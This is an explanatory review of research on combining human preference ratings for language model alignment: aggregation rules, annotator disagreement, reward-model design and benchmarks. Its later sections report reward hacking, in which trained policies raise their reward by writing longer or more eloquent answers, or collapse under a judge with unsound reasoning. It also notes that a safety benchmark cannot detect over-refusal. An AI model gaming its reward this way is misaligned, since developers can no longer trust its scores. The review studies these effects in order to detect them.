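*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared rules for aggregating ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five of the 1,761 answers, so each answer had an average of 3.1 raters. All the prompts were about gender. A 7-billion-parameter model without safety training wrote the answers, sometimes with an instruction to respond as a particular kind of person, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

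Participants rated their agreement with statements about an answer's toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". On average, they differed on 85.3 percent of the answers. This figure overstates the conflict, because it counts as a disagreement when one participant chose "agree" and another chose "strongly agree".

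Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The table shows what each rule would record if two raters agreed that an answer was toxic and one strongly disagreed. Ali and colleagues don't report how many training pairs each rule produced, so the third column gives the number of labels their design implies.

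| Rule | Label in the example | Labels in total | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | Strongly disagree, agree, agree | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | Neutral | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority | Agree | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater only | Strongly disagree or agree | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | None | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information, and that majority voting and consensus filters suppress minority views.

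### What explains the gain from keeping every rating?

The rules differ in how much data they keep, as well as in how they treat disagreement. Requiring full consensus discards about 85 percent of the answers and leaves 260 labels, less than a twentieth of the number available when every answer is kept. It may have performed poorly only because 260 labels are too few.

The amount of data can't explain the whole pattern, though. Averaging leaves one label per answer, as majority voting does, yet it came within 0.013 of keeping all ratings. Averaging also erases the disagreement. In the example, the label would be "neutral", as if everyone had been indifferent. So a record of who disagreed doesn't seem to account for most of the gain.

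Averaging uses every rating and the distance between them. Majority voting often can't use either with so few raters on a five-point scale. Two raters who disagree always tie, and so do three who give three different ratings. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, so their majority label was often one rater's opinion. This probably explains why majority voting did hardly better than using a single rater.

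Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much the grading contributes. With the five points merged into three, toxicity fell by 0.225, and with them merged into two, it fell by 0.198. The two-point reduction was 0.044 smaller than the five-point one, about half of the 0.084 lost to majority voting. Graded labels may explain part of the advantage, but binary labels from every rater still reduced toxicity more than five-point majority labels.

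This comparison is rough because the binary version left out the neutral ratings, so it had less data, and because nobody actually rated the answers on a two-point scale. A clean test would use the same number of training pairs for every rule and test each rule with each scale.

Less toxicity also doesn't mean a model represents more people. A developer could reduce toxicity by following only the most easily offended rater. The experiment supports using all the ratings a developer has paid for, but GPT-4o-mini's scores don't measure whether people in the minority would see their views reflected in the trained models.

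### DPO and GRPO with two values

Ali and colleagues also trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, keeping all ratings. GPT-4o-mini judged emotional awareness as present or absent.

| Training | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on toxicity ratings | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| DPO on emotional awareness ratings | −0.146 | +0.083 |
| DPO on both | −0.159 | +0.084 |
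| GRPO on both | −0.020 | +0.029 |

Training on both emotional awareness and toxicity reduced toxicity less than training on toxicity alone. The two sets of labels sometimes conflict, since 20.8 percent of the answers that participants rated as emotionally aware were also rated toxic. When the pairs are pooled, DPO training determines the balance between the two values without anyone choosing it.

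DPO had about eight times GRPO's effect on toxicity and three times its effect on emotional awareness. This is weak evidence against GRPO. Ali and colleagues converted the ratings into rewards, with "strongly disagree" on toxicity earning a reward of 1 and "strongly agree" a reward of 0. But GRPO scores new answers, which no participant had seen, and the paper doesn't describe a reward model or any other way of rating them. If all the new answers to a prompt received the same stored rating, their rewards would be equal and GRPO would get no training signal.

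None of the four experiments therefore shows how aggregation affects a separately trained reward model.

### Raters from different groups

The raters' backgrounds predicted some of their ratings. Ali and colleagues report the differences as percentage changes in the odds of a higher rating, which are easy to misread.

| Raters | Compared with | Quality | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | −18% |
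| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | −21% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | +28% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | +58% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | +44% |
| Ages 51 to 60 | Ages 18 to 30 | Helpfulness | −41% |

If a woman has a 50 percent chance of agreeing that an answer is toxic, a similar man has a 45 percent chance, because his odds are 18 percent lower. People in the two countries did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

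To test whether these differences affect a trained policy, Ali and colleagues used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'.

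These effects are small compared with the effect of the aggregation rule. All seven models also learned from the same samples of people, so their agreement doesn't rule out a chance difference between the samples. Splitting the raters at random and training a model on each half would show how large such differences usually are.

The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. Black participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, but GPT-4o-mini gave lower emotional awareness scores to the models trained on Black participants' ratings than to those trained on White participants' ratings. Its scores may reflect the White participants' idea of emotional awareness. Two experts checked 50 of the scores and agreed with 85 percent, but this doesn't settle whose idea the scores reflect. Researchers would have to ask a group's members whether the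 model trained on their ratings serves them.

Using a separate model for each group would still mean going against many people's judgments, because members of the same group often disagreed about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### The people behind the labels

A developer can't decide whose judgments should count without knowing who made them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Before talking to any model, its 1,500 participants from 75 countries described their backgrounds, their personal values and, in two to five sentences, how they wanted AI to behave. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the dataset to study personalized training, participants then rated up to four models' answers to their opening prompt on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which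 recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see.

Even a dataset that keeps every rating includes only the judgments of the people recruited to give them, so it matters who is recruited. PRISM includes samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to each country's census by age, gender and ethnicity. In Ali and colleagues' sample, 53.6 percent of participants were liberal or leaned liberal, 27.4 percent were in the center and 19.0 percent were conservative or leaned conservative.

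Suppose 70 percent of the liberals, half of the center and 30 percent of the conservatives prefer A. In that sample, A wins with 57 percent of the vote. If the developer gives the three groups equal weight,

$$P(A) = \sum_g w_g\, p_g = \frac{0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3}{3} = 0.5,$$

and the reward model should score the two answers equally. Here $w_g$ is a group's weight and $p_g$ is the share of its members who prefer A. The ratings can supply $p_g$, but the developer has to choose $w_g$. Population shares are an obvious choice for a public service, while a children's hospital might give more weight to parents and nurses.

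Profiles may help less with prediction than expected. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) trained reward models on about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from Community Alignment, then studied which features of a pair predicted how well the reward model learned it. In PRISM, the annotator's characteristics mattered only modestly, and the strongest predictor was which language models had written the answers.

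The annotator's characteristics mattered more in Community Alignment, mainly because the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from the least educated annotators. Nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so the apparent difference between social groups may come partly from how the researchers recruited them.

### Ratings without a settled preference

All these rules assume that each rating expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings don't, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research dating back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave barely related answers.

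Ghafouri and colleagues looked for PRISM participants who had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 comparisons, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. Forty-four of those 136 involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model, and the researchers sorted these 44 by likely cause.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
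| A preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| A mistake in the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a statement about leading an insurrection got 63 and 85 |

These are shares of the inconsistent cases, so they don't show that most annotators lack preferences. Someone with no view about a greeting may still have firm views about family duty. PRISM participants also rated several answers at once, so the same greeting could reasonably get 100 beside worse replies and 50 beside better ones. A preference pair records only which answer was rated higher, and that may not change when both ratings shift.

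The evidence about harm is more relevant to values. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that differed only in wording, not meaning. Ratings of the two wordings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

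The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 percent of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgments, rather than just adding random noise that averages out.

Part of this link may come from the rating scale. Someone who rates every prompt between 90 and 100 can never give two ratings 15 points apart, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Filtering for consistency would then favor people who find nearly everything harmful, and the 18.6 percent would partly reflect a change in whose values count. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close votes, so the 18.6 percent can't show the effect of inconsistency until it is compared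 with the result of random removal.

The annotators' demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't avoid it by recruiting different groups. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model.

### Telling noise from disagreement

A six-to-four vote looks the same whether six people always choose A and four always choose B, or all ten are undecided and each has a 60 percent chance of choosing A on any given day. Showing annotators the same pair twice, which can expose careless work, also separates these two cases. An undecided annotator repeats the earlier choice with probability

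$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52,$$

while an annotator with a firm view always does. If 90 percent of annotators repeat their choice, most of the split is real disagreement. If about half do, there is little disagreement to preserve.

Besides repeating items, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend three checks. The first is to reword an item without changing its meaning. A changed answer suggests that the wording decided the choice. The second is to swap the order of the answers. If the annotator then chooses a different answer, this suggests that position mattered more than content. The third is to ask about the same value in another situation, since someone who puts family duty first in one dispute should tend to do so in others.

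Annotators can pass all these checks and still interpret the question differently. One may consistently read "helpful" as informative and another as comforting. Their written reasons can reveal this, and clearer instructions would help. Training a separate model for each annotator wouldn't be the right response to this kind of disagreement.

Developers could estimate how much of the disagreement on each topic is stable by having the same annotators rate a small subset of items again. They could then average the ratings on topics where annotators keep changing their minds, and keep them separate on topics where annotators hold to opposing views.

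Disagreement can also come from forcing people to pick one answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to accept or reject each of three answers to prompts about local issues, with three people judging each of the 107 prompts. For 79 percent of prompts, at least two of the three people accepted more than one answer. For example, a Malaysian asked when the country became independent might accept both 1957, when Malaya gained independence, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

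Chua and colleagues argue that picking a single winner discards answers with majority support. This is true, and 79 percent of prompts had two or more such answers. But participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, the figure would still have been about 80 percent. The study shows that people find many answers acceptable, but only the participants' written justifications can show whether they had distinct cultural reasons.

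Asking about acceptability is still useful, because it can reveal an answer that everyone would accept even if few people rank it first.

### Reward models that predict disagreement

Training a reward model on vote shares preserves a split among annotators only as a small gap between the two answers' scores, and two answers that everyone finds equally good also have a small gap. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested whether reward models could identify the pairs on which annotators disagreed. Models that gave each answer a single score did slightly worse than chance, even when trained on every annotator's label. Models that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer did much better.

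A common version predicts a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer. If scores follow a normal distribution, the probability that someone prefers answer 1 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This model can represent a divisive answer, but preference pairs don't determine its numbers. A vote of six to four fits a gap of 0.36 with both standard deviations at 1, and it fits a gap of 1.07 with both at 3. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number never changes a prediction.

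*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale with two extra labels per answer, one for whether its quality passes a low bar and one for whether it passes a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1, and an answer has an 84 percent chance of passing the low bar and a 50 percent chance of passing the high one. The 50 percent chance puts the mean at 1. The 84 percent chance puts the low bar one standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is 2.

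They trained small reward models on four datasets with several judgments per pair. The table shows results for two of these datasets with a 3-billion-parameter model. PPE-P tests reward models on human votes. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better, and always predicting 50 percent would give 0.25.

| Training data and reward model | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
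|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Bradley-Terry on vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, Bradley-Terry on majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| MultiPref, mean and variance | 73.2% | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| MultiPref, mean and variance with extra labels | 80.4% | 58.2% | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3, Bradley-Terry on vote shares | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, Bradley-Terry on majority labels | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |
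| HelpSteer3, mean and variance | 78.7% | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| HelpSteer3, mean and variance with extra labels | 83.8% | 61.4% | 0.246 |

On both datasets, reward models trained on majority labels gave worse probabilities for human votes than those trained on vote shares. The majority-label models were overconfident, as the opening arithmetic predicts, and their Brier scores were worse than always guessing 50 percent. Their accuracy on RewardBench was higher than that of the vote-share models after training on MultiPref, but lower after training on HelpSteer3. RewardBench labels only a winner, so it can't measure how well a reward model represents a divided vote.

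Without the extra labels, predicting a variance did about as well as Bradley-Terry on vote shares. Adding the labels raised accuracy on RewardBench considerably, but in these runs they came from DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a far larger model than the one being trained. The Bradley-Terry models didn't receive these labels, so the gain may come from copying a stronger judge. One model's rating of an answer's quality also doesn't measure how much people disagree about it.

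Fang and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO against reward models that had learned from MultiPref. Policies soon got worse through reward hacking when the reward model used majority labels, or a mean and variance without the extra labels. The mean-and-variance version with the extra labels stayed stable, which is a practical reason to avoid majority labels. However, another single-score reward model graded the policies, so we can't tell from this result whether they served people with different views.

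With a mean and a standard deviation, a developer can also penalize divisive answers:

$$r_q = r + \Phi^{-1}(q)\, s.$$

For $q = 0.1$, the multiplier is −1.28. An answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −1.56, while one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.14 and ranks higher. Low values of $q$ gave the best results in best-of-N. The same rule would rank a bland message to the brother above one that most annotators love and a few hate, so the choice of $q$ is a value judgment.

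### Using a person's own values

Instead of averaging over people, a developer can adapt the model's answers to each user. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses a newer version of Schwartz's theory, with 19 values. The study selected 152 widely differing profiles from a representative sample of 959 Americans who had completed a 57-item questionnaire.

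Their method picks the values that matter for each question. A language model gives every value a relevance $r_v$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the method multiplies it by the user's score $u_v$, which is positive for values the person ranks above their own average:

$$s_v = u_v\, r_v.$$

Suppose the sister scores 0.9 for caring, 1.2 for tradition and −0.4 for independence. If her question is fully relevant to caring and independence but only half relevant to tradition, multiplying each score by its relevance gives 0.9 for caring, 0.6 for tradition and −0.4 for independence. The method instructs the model to emphasize caring and tradition, the two highest, and to give less weight to independence.

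Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared this with other ways of personalizing Llama 3.1 8B, using invented requests for advice that involve conflicting values. The second column is the rank correlation between the user's values and those GPT-4o-mini found in the answer. The third is GPT-4o's rating of the reasoning, out of 5.

| What personalizes the answer | Match with the user's values | Quality of reasoning |
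|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values, plus activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values, plus DPO | 0.522 | 3.41 |

For the DPO version, they trained a small set of additional weights for each value, then combined the sets for the selected values. No version used a reward model.

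Demographic details made almost no difference, which is another reason to doubt that groups represent people's values well. Ali and colleagues' group models did differ slightly, but they learned from the groups' ratings, while the model here had only its own assumptions about what such people value. Selecting the relevant values worked better than listing all of them.

The automatic scores probably overstate how much a reader would notice. When 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed particular values, ratings for the selected values rose only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. They rated the version with selected values in the prompt, not the stronger DPO version. They also weren't asked whether they would prefer advice that matched their own values.

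Personalization worked least well for people who prioritize power, status and achievement, possibly because the model's earlier training had discouraged those values. It also requires sensitive information about each user, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that someone could use that information to manipulate that user.

A value profile settles whose judgment should count only when the answer mainly affects the person asking. If the sister values family duty and her brother values independence, a model that follows her profile will advise her to press him to visit. That advice affects him too, but the model has no profile for him.

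## Did the reward model and the policy learn what was annotated?

Careful annotation can fail to change how a policy answers. Suppose annotators compare many drafts of the message to the brother and usually choose the gentler one. A developer can check whether the reward model also scores the gentler draft higher in pairs it hasn't seen, and whether it does so because the draft is gentler or only because gentler drafts tend to be longer. The developer can then test whether the policy trained on these scores writes gentler messages.

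### Predicting held-out labels

Held-out accuracy is the share of pairs not used in training on which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Even an ideal reward model can't reach 100 percent on human labels, because annotators disagree. According to *DMoERM* (2024), people who label the same pairs generally agree 60 to 75 percent of the time.

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers the more popular answer in a pair. The best a reward model can do is to pick that answer, which matches a random annotator's choice with probability $p$. Two annotators agree with probability

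$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If $p$ is the same for every pair, 75 percent agreement means that $p$ is 0.85, and 60 percent agreement means that it is 0.72. If annotators are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the highest possible accuracy equals the agreement rate. The highest possible accuracy is therefore between 75 and 85 percent when agreement is 75 percent, and between 60 and 72 percent when agreement is 60 percent. Unless a study reports agreement, readers can't tell whether a reward model with 70 percent accuracy has a lot left to learn or nothing at all.

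Results for strong language models fit this account. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine judges from DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On the two benchmarks that use human preferences, the judges scored between 76 and 80 percent (HelpSteer3) and between 63 and 70 percent (PPE-P). All nine scored above 90 percent on pairs with a verifiably better answer.

Wrong labels in the test set also make reward models look more alike than they are. If 30 percent of the test labels are wrong at random, true accuracies of 90 and 80 percent appear as 66 and 62 percent. Shen and colleagues found that reward models tolerate random mistakes well, but that result concerns training labels. A developer who can collect several labels per pair for only some of the pairs should do so for those in the test set.

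Value annotation may raise the limit that annotator disagreement places on reward model accuracy. In a small test for *DMoERM*, annotators who first rated five qualities, such as readability and logic, agreed more often on the better answer than annotators who chose directly.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are. *Diverging Preferences* reports that the gap between reward models' scores was about as wide for disputed pairs as for pairs with high agreement. A reward model can therefore be accurate and still score a contested value judgment as if it were settled.

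### RewardBench 2

One way to avoid disagreement is to test reward models only on questions where one answer is clearly better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 such prompts in six domains. About 70 percent are unpublished prompts from real users, so reward models are less likely to have seen them already.

| Domain | Prompts | What should score highest |
|---|---|---|
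| Focus | 495 | An answer to the question asked, over off-topic ones |
| Factuality | 475 | An accurate answer, over ones with errors |
| Safety | 450 | An answer that declines the request, over ones that comply |
| Math | 183 | A correct solution |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | An answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Ties | 102 | Every correct answer, over every wrong one |

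In every domain except Ties, the reward model scores one right answer and three wrong ones, and gets credit only if it scores the right one highest. Random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. The test is harder than comparing two answers. A reward model that ranks the right answer above each wrong one 90 percent of the time, independently, would succeed on 73 percent of prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 percent on this test but 90.1 percent when Lai and colleagues split the same material into pairs and left out Ties.

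Ties contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. For example, if it gives red 5, green 4.5 and brown 2, the gap is 2.5 and the spread is 0.5, so it meets both criteria. A large spread would push the policy towards giving the same correct answer every time.

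The final score weights the six domains equally, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as each Focus prompt. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model had the highest score, 84.1 percent. It scored 98.4 on Focus but only 66.3 on precise instructions.

Malik and colleagues chose the benchmark's safety prompts conservatively, to avoid cases where users might disagree about the right response. This is the benchmark's main strength but also its main limitation for testing annotations about values, because the prompts rarely test whether a reward model has learned how annotators weigh family duty against independence. The safety domain also can't detect excessive caution, because a reward model that always favored refusals would do well on it.

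### Which features raise the score

A reward model can choose the right answer because of something the annotators didn't care about. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to measure this and applied it to HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text in the dataset for 19 features. Two, helpfulness and harmlessness, were target features, which the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were spoiler features, which a reward model might learn by accident.

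They then fitted a regression to the reward model's scores:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ is a separate constant for each pair that accounts for the shared prompt. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, called the feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

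Revel and colleagues compared two versions of a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, one trained on three datasets and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. With HH-RLHF included, the imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Both versions' scores span 14 to 15 points, so scale alone does not explain the change. Training on the annotators' choices taught the reward model to score harmlessness higher, although eloquence still raised its scores.

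The regression controls only for the listed features. If harmless answers tend to apologize, for example, some of the 2.09 may be a reward for apologizing. The researchers also chose to classify eloquence as a spoiler, but annotators may well have wanted eloquent answers.

Rewriting the answers tests the effect of style more directly. Revel and colleagues had another language model restyle 1 percent of the pairs without changing their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74 to 71 percent. Of the features they examined, only tone had a significant effect. The odds that a correct ranking became wrong rose by 13 percent when the chosen answer lost its positive tone, and by 12 percent when the rejected answer gained one. These effects are small, but they suggest that the reward model somewhat rewards a positive tone.

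### Pairs the reward model gets wrong

Revel and colleagues define a reward model's alignment resistance as the share of pairs in which it scores the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. It was 26 percent after training on HH-RLHF. The paper's abstract seems to limit this figure to pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the annotators, but the results give it as a share of all pairs. The reward model had trained on this dataset, so the figure is not a held-out error rate.

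The next table compares the reward model's rankings before and after that training. The last column shows how often GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human annotator.

| Ranking before and after | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 26% | 74% |
| Right both times | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong both times | 18% | 34% |
| Right, then wrong | 8% | 47% |

On the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times, GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with the annotator too. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models share a standard of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the annotators'. Many of these labels may also be mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73 percent of all pairs, so the agreement rates must be based on the remaining 27 percent.

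The 26 percent therefore includes wrong labels, nearly identical answers and real errors by the reward model. A developer could separate them by asking several new annotators to judge a sample of these pairs. If most of the new annotators agree with the reward model, the original label was probably wrong, but if they agree with the original annotator, the reward model made a real error.

### Testing one user's preferences

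Test pairs can also isolate a preference if the two answers are similar in general quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started from questions that each came with a list of points the particular user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and one that avoided them.

Human raters confirmed the intended difference in all 2,830 pairs. On a five-point scale, the chosen answers averaged at least 4.84 for meeting the user's criteria, and the rejected ones averaged below 1.5. The rejected answers were also less helpful, averaging 4.30 to 4.55 compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the chosen ones, although Ma and colleagues say the answers differ only in whether they meet the criteria. A reward model could therefore get some pairs right by recognizing helpfulness alone.

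The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94 percent, from Gemini 3 Flash. The reward models received no information about the user in this main test, so it measures how well general standards predict one person's wishes, not whether a reward model can learn them. Adding the user's past questions lowered accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of criteria. Reward models seem to make better use of explicit statements of what someone wants than of raw evidence about that person.

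### From the reward model to the policy

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice. In their best-of-N experiment, 113 reward models chose from the same 16 answers to each prompt. The prompts came from seven tests in areas such as mathematics, code and factual knowledge. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

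The benchmark predicted PPO results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3, with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved on the same preference data. Better annotation could therefore raise a reward model's benchmark score by many points without improving the policy.

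This leveling off happened when the reward model and the policy were well matched. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different line of models, such as Llama's own instruction-tuned version instead of Tulu. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models didn't improve the policy at all, and a weaker KL penalty didn't fix this.

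Best-of-N only requires the reward model to rank answers that the policy already writes, while PPO changes the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the policy may then produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a good reward model's training recipe to train their own, starting from a model related to their policy.

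Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out. Training barely changes if a reward model misranks two bad answers that the policy almost never writes, but if it overrates a bad answer that the policy writes often, training will make that answer more common. The paper proposes versions of accuracy that account for the harm of each error. They usually predict the policy's performance better, but the correlation can still be weak.

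### Reward hacking and reward model size

A policy can raise its score without improving on the annotated value if the reward model also rewards another feature. In the SEAL regression, a policy whose answers are already harmless could gain 0.81 points by making them more eloquent. The reward keeps rising during this kind of reward hacking, so detecting it requires comparing the reward with an independent measure of quality.

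In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The reward models scored between 92.0 and 95.2 percent on the original RewardBench, but the resulting policies differed more clearly. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, and its ArenaHard score dropped substantially when corrected for style. With the largest, answer lengths were much more stable and the style-corrected score was the highest. The largest also gave about 3 percent higher accuracy on a mathematics competition, while results on code hardly differed.

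Training against the 7-billion-parameter reward model also tended to collapse. Wang and colleagues extended the stable period from 350 steps to 950, first by changing how the loss was averaged and then by squeezing each group's rewards into the range −1 to 1. The second change raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by 2.1 points but lowered the style-corrected score by 0.8, so preventing a collapse doesn't ensure that the policy learns the right thing.

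They also found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made RLHF training unstable, so they took their RLHF prompts from that data. This agrees with what Malik and colleagues observed about mismatched prompts.

### Two judges with similar accuracy

Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models that seemed equally good, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. They used each one as the judge in PPO training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy received a reward of 1 when the judge preferred its answer to a fixed reference answer, and −1 otherwise.

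The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following when Qwen3-14B was the judge, but its average score on the same tests collapsed when RRM-32B was the judge.

Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' reasons for their choices. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and a short bulleted list of suggestions, and the other lectures the user about the amygdala. A judge that prefers the first answer because of its bullet points makes the right choice for the wrong reason. A policy trained by that judge would learn to add bullet points, even to answers that offer no sympathy.

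They call such a case spurious correctness and measure it as the share of a judge's correct choices that have unsound reasons.

| Test | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-P | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

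The measure requires a reference reason for every pair. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro combined the comments of up to three human annotators into one explanation. The other two datasets have only labels, so Gemini wrote a reason that would justify each label. Gemini then checked whether the judge had identified the same deciding factor as the reference reason.

The HelpSteer3 figures are the most convincing because they are based on people's own reasons. The other two tests use inferred reasons, which may not be the ones that decided the choice. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rates of unsound reasons of any model tested, from 1.6 to 5.6 percent, which is unsurprising since it wrote and graded the references. Lai and colleagues compared its grading with human judgments on only 53 examples, where agreement was good (F1 of 0.90).

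### Training a judge to give sound reasons

Training usually rewards a generative reward model whenever it chooses the right answer. Lai and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 only if the choice was right and the reason matched the reference, and 0 otherwise. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the reasons during training because Gemini would have cost too much.

The table shows each judge's results on HelpSteer3 and the average score on eight tests for a policy trained with that judge. Before that training, the policy averaged 53.9.

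| Judge | Accuracy | Unsound reasons | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for choices | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for choices and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for choices | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for choices and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

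Rewarding the larger judge only for its choice made it more accurate but made its reasons worse. Rewarding both the choice and the reasons produced the best policy at each size, which scored about 2 points higher than the policy from rewarding the choice alone. The policies improved most in open-ended conversation, but their mathematics and science scores mostly fell slightly below where they started.

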